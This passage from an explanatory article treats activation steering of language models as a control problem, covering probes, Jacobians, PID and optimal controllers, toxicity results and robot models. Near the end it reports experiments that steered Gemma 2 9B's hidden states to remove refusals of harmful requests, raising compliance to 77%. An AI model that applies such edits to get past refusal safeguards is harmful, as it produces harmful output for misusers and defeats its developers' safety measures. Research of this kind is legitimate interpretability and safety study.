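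An edit at a late layer passes through only the few remaining layers and C. If the edit is at an earlier token, attention in those layers must also carry it to the current prediction. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes this in a model that takes images as well as text. Steering the image tokens worked best at early layers. Setting their hidden states to zero was catastrophic at early layers, but doing so after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the text's coherence, apparently because later layers no longer use them.

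The product C·A(L−1)···A(l+1) also determines which changes in the hidden state are visible in the output. If it maps u to zero, then, at least to first order, u is unobservable in the classical sense and editing along u doesn't change the output. A probe may still be able to read u, because it adds a sensor on the hidden state itself.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) averages each direction's squared effect over data, and warns that real inputs may rarely excite some directions to which the output is highly sensitive. Editing along such a direction could have a large effect even though a probe would find little there.

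### A number that a probe can read and the output ignores

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, x and y. Every layer leaves x alone and overwrites y with a copy of x, and the output is x:

new x = x, new y = x, output = x

A probe that reads y gets the value of x right at every depth, because x and y always match on ordinary inputs. Editing y breaks that match but never changes the output, whatever the depth or strength of the edit. If there is a next layer, it erases the edit, and after the last layer the output doesn't depend on y.

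*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports something similar for a grammatical relation. Steering along a direction derived from a probe had no effect at any tested strength. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from another example changed the model's behaviour at certain layers, so the state contained information the model used, but the probe had found a different direction.

Now give the toy model a third number, z, which normally equals x. Each layer keeps z and replaces x with the average of x and z. A probe on any of the three numbers is perfect. An edit of +4 changes the output as follows:

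| Numbers edited | No layers left | 1 layer left | 2 layers left | 3 layers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| x and z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The redundant copy in z gradually undoes an edit to x, so editing x works best late. Editing z works best early, because z affects the output only through later layers. If we can edit only x, pushing it after every layer keeps it away from z's value. This could explain the pattern in *Stories in Space*, where an edit at one layer faded but edits at a range of layers lasted. Real self-repair may work differently, but the toy model shows that a concept need not have a single best layer to edit, even when probes read it equally well at every layer.

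### Testing the formula in real models

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, apply the formula to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 50 concepts. They measure a concept by the total probability of a set of tokens associated with it. Let J be the product of Jacobians from the edited layer to the output, v the edit, and r a list with a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token. Then

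change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(J·v) · σ(r) · corr(r, J·v)

where σ is a standard deviation and corr a correlation, both weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.

The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the edit changes the output in any way. The second, responsiveness, is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability in the context. It falls from 0.5 when P is 50% to 0.03 when P is 0.1%, so the same edit has about a sixteenth of the effect at the lower probability. The third, alignment, is whether the change favours the concept's tokens or others.

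Steering requires high capacity, responsiveness and alignment. On 16,000 passages of web text, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed that concept.

The output was sensitive to very few directions. The effective number was between 23 and 47 for the typical layer, around 1% of the hidden state's dimensions, with 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in deeper ones. Directions from a difference of averages had 26% more capacity than probe directions, which helps explain why they often steer better.

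Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 most sensitive directions. These probes steered 17 to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But they often steered no better than the difference of averages, so someone who already uses that vector has less to gain.

The best direction for a concept also changes with context. The best directions in two contexts were nearly at right angles in early layers, and in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. When Shafran and Geva used the best direction from one context in another, it kept less than a tenth of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in late ones. This is a serious problem for any fixed steering vector, especially at early layers.

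### Feedback across layers

If later layers weaken an edit, one remedy is to check the state after each layer and apply another correction. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues point out that many steering methods resemble a proportional controller, which applies a correction proportional to the remaining error. They define the error as the difference between the average states of the target examples and the examples to be changed.

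A proportional controller can get stuck. Suppose every layer takes 1 off a feature, and the controller adds half of the remaining gap to the target. Once the gap is 2, the controller adds exactly what the layer removes, and the gap never closes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add two terms:

push = Kp · error + Ki · (sum of past errors) + Kd · (change in error)

Kp, Ki and Kd are constants. The integral term sums the errors so far, so it keeps growing while an error remains and eventually adds the correction that was missing. It can also overshoot, because the sum is still large when the error reaches zero. The derivative term resists rapid changes in the error.

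Tests of the controller used an untrained model with 150 layers and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With the proportional term alone, part of the initial error remained. The integral term removed it but overshot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. The comparison with a steady state is loose, though, since Qwen has only 36 layers, each with different weights. The controller also uses vectors computed in advance from average errors, so it doesn't adjust to individual prompts.

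### Planning the pushes in advance

A controller that knows the Jacobians can also account for what later layers will do. Suppose we want to raise the final value of a feature by 4 and can push before and after a layer that doubles it. A single push would have to be 4 after the layer or 2 before it, giving a sum of squares of 16 or 4. Pushing by 1.6 before and 0.8 after has the same effect and gives the smallest possible sum of squares, 3.2. So the best plan by this measure uses both places and pushes harder where the later layers amplify more.

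Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, do this for every layer with a classical method called the linear quadratic regulator. It minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared pushes. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards, giving a matrix K(l) for each layer. The push is then

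u(l) = (target(l) − v·h(l)) · K(l)·v

where v is the difference of averages scaled to length 1. The size of the push depends on the actual hidden state, so this controller does respond to the prompt.

Recomputing the Jacobians for every prompt would take too much compute, so Skifstad and colleagues compute K once and reuse it. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar for different inputs. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they scored the similarity of the directions that 50 Jacobians amplify most, from 0 to 1. The score was about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle layers, where even related prompts reached only about 0.5. The linear model is therefore least dependable in the middle layers, where people steer most often.

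A layer can behave similarly on two prompts even when the best edit at that layer is quite different, so Skifstad and colleagues' finding can be consistent with how much Shafran and Geva found the best direction to vary. Skifstad and colleagues compare one layer at a time, and small differences can add up over twenty layers. Shafran and Geva also weight the result by token probabilities, which differ between contexts.

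Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the state can stray from the planned path. With δ(i) for the deviation at layer i, each layer adds at most

e(i) + ½·M(i)·‖δ(i)‖²

to the error, before later layers shrink or amplify it. Here e(i) is the mismatch between the average path and what the layer actually computes, and M(i) measures how curved the layer's response is. The limit held in ten test runs on Gemma. However, they estimated M from samples of the model's behaviour, so this isn't a guarantee for every prompt.

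The method greatly reduced toxic text. The table gives the share of toxic continuations, with perplexity in brackets. The middle column is a PID controller with the same targets but without the Jacobians.

| Model | Unsteered | PID, same targets | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% (9.0) | 0.80% (11.7) | 0.18% (12.3) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% (6.7) | 0.66% (8.1) | 0.12% (8.4) |
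| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.26% (8.3) | 0.60% (8.2) | 0.12% (9.0) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.72% (8.6) | 0.28% (8.9) | 0.22% (8.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64% (7.7) | 2.32% (6.7) | 1.12% (7.9) |

The paper describes the reduction as 30-fold to more than 50-fold, but it is 17-fold for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 5-fold for the largest Llama. Much of the reduction comes from the targets and the feedback, which the simpler controller also uses.

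The same experiments include the method from *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. It produced less toxic text than Mean-AcT, a proportional method, in only two of six models, but it had lower perplexity in all six.

Optimal control raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's combined score for truth and informativeness from 55 to 85 on questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 83% to 75%. The comparison with older methods on this test is doubtful because two of them have identical scores, down to the margins of error, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, which is probably a copying mistake. None of these tests identifies a best layer, since the controller intervenes at every layer.

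### Observing and controlling a robot's behaviour

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two concepts to models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A feature, such as how the robot grasps a mug, is "feature-observable" at a layer if a single function can compute it from the hidden state for every input, so "observable" here does mean readable by a probe. The feature is "feature-controllable" if a single rule for editing that layer brings the robot's behaviour into a chosen range for every input.

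They treat the two properties as independent, but build their controller from a probe. It makes the smallest edit that moves the probe's reading into the target range, and makes none if the reading is already there. With this controller, the robot showed the preferred behaviour in these shares of trials:

| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Changed prompt | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 73% |
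| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The formula guarantees only the probe's reading, as with the pushes Gao and colleagues calculated. The robot still chose the wrong grasp in about a quarter of the steered grasping trials.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* defines stricter tests. "Strong decodability" requires the same probe to work, without retraining, after a change such as an instruction to pick up a different object. This test rules out a probe that always gives the red mug's position because the mug was the only target in training. Steerability depends on how closely an edit reproduces what the model would have done if the input had changed.

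### Limits of the linear picture

The Jacobian describes only small changes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the terms a linear formula leaves out grow with the square of the edit's size, so doubling the edit roughly quadruples the error. For example, if we add *a* to the second number of the state (1, 0) and normalise the result to length 1, the second number becomes a/√(1 + a²). The linear approximation is simply *a*, which is close for a = 0.1, where the true value is 0.10, but not for a = 2, where it is 0.89. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that normalisation limits what later layers can add in response to a push of any size.

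Updating the Jacobian as the state moves doesn't necessarily help. *FishBack* (2026) steers in 30 steps with a Jacobian computed once at the start. Recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, because noise in the new estimates outweighed the benefit of updating them.

A single hidden state is also only part of the system's state. Each token has its own hidden state, and attention links them, so for a text of 1,000 tokens the full state after a layer of Llama 3 8B has about 4 million numbers. Skifstad and colleagues plan only for the last position. Shafran and Geva show what this can miss with the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Steering towards "green" at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the predicted effect of steering at the end, although the output was generally more sensitive to edits at the end.

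An edit that changes one generated token can also change everything after it, because that token becomes part of the next input. Skifstad and colleagues leave this effect out of their planning and apply the controller anew at each token. The model could therefore still produce an unintended answer even if the controller keeps every hidden state near its target.

Even reaching the right value at the right layer may not produce the intended behaviour. Skifstad and colleagues also tried to stop models from refusing harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B, refusals fell from 100% to zero, but the model complied with only 14% of the requests and neither refused nor did what the prompt asked in the rest. Steering at every token position instead of only the last raised compliance to 77%. They suggest that complying is related to not refusing but separate from it in the hidden state, at least at the last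 token, so the controller may have reached its target without producing compliance.
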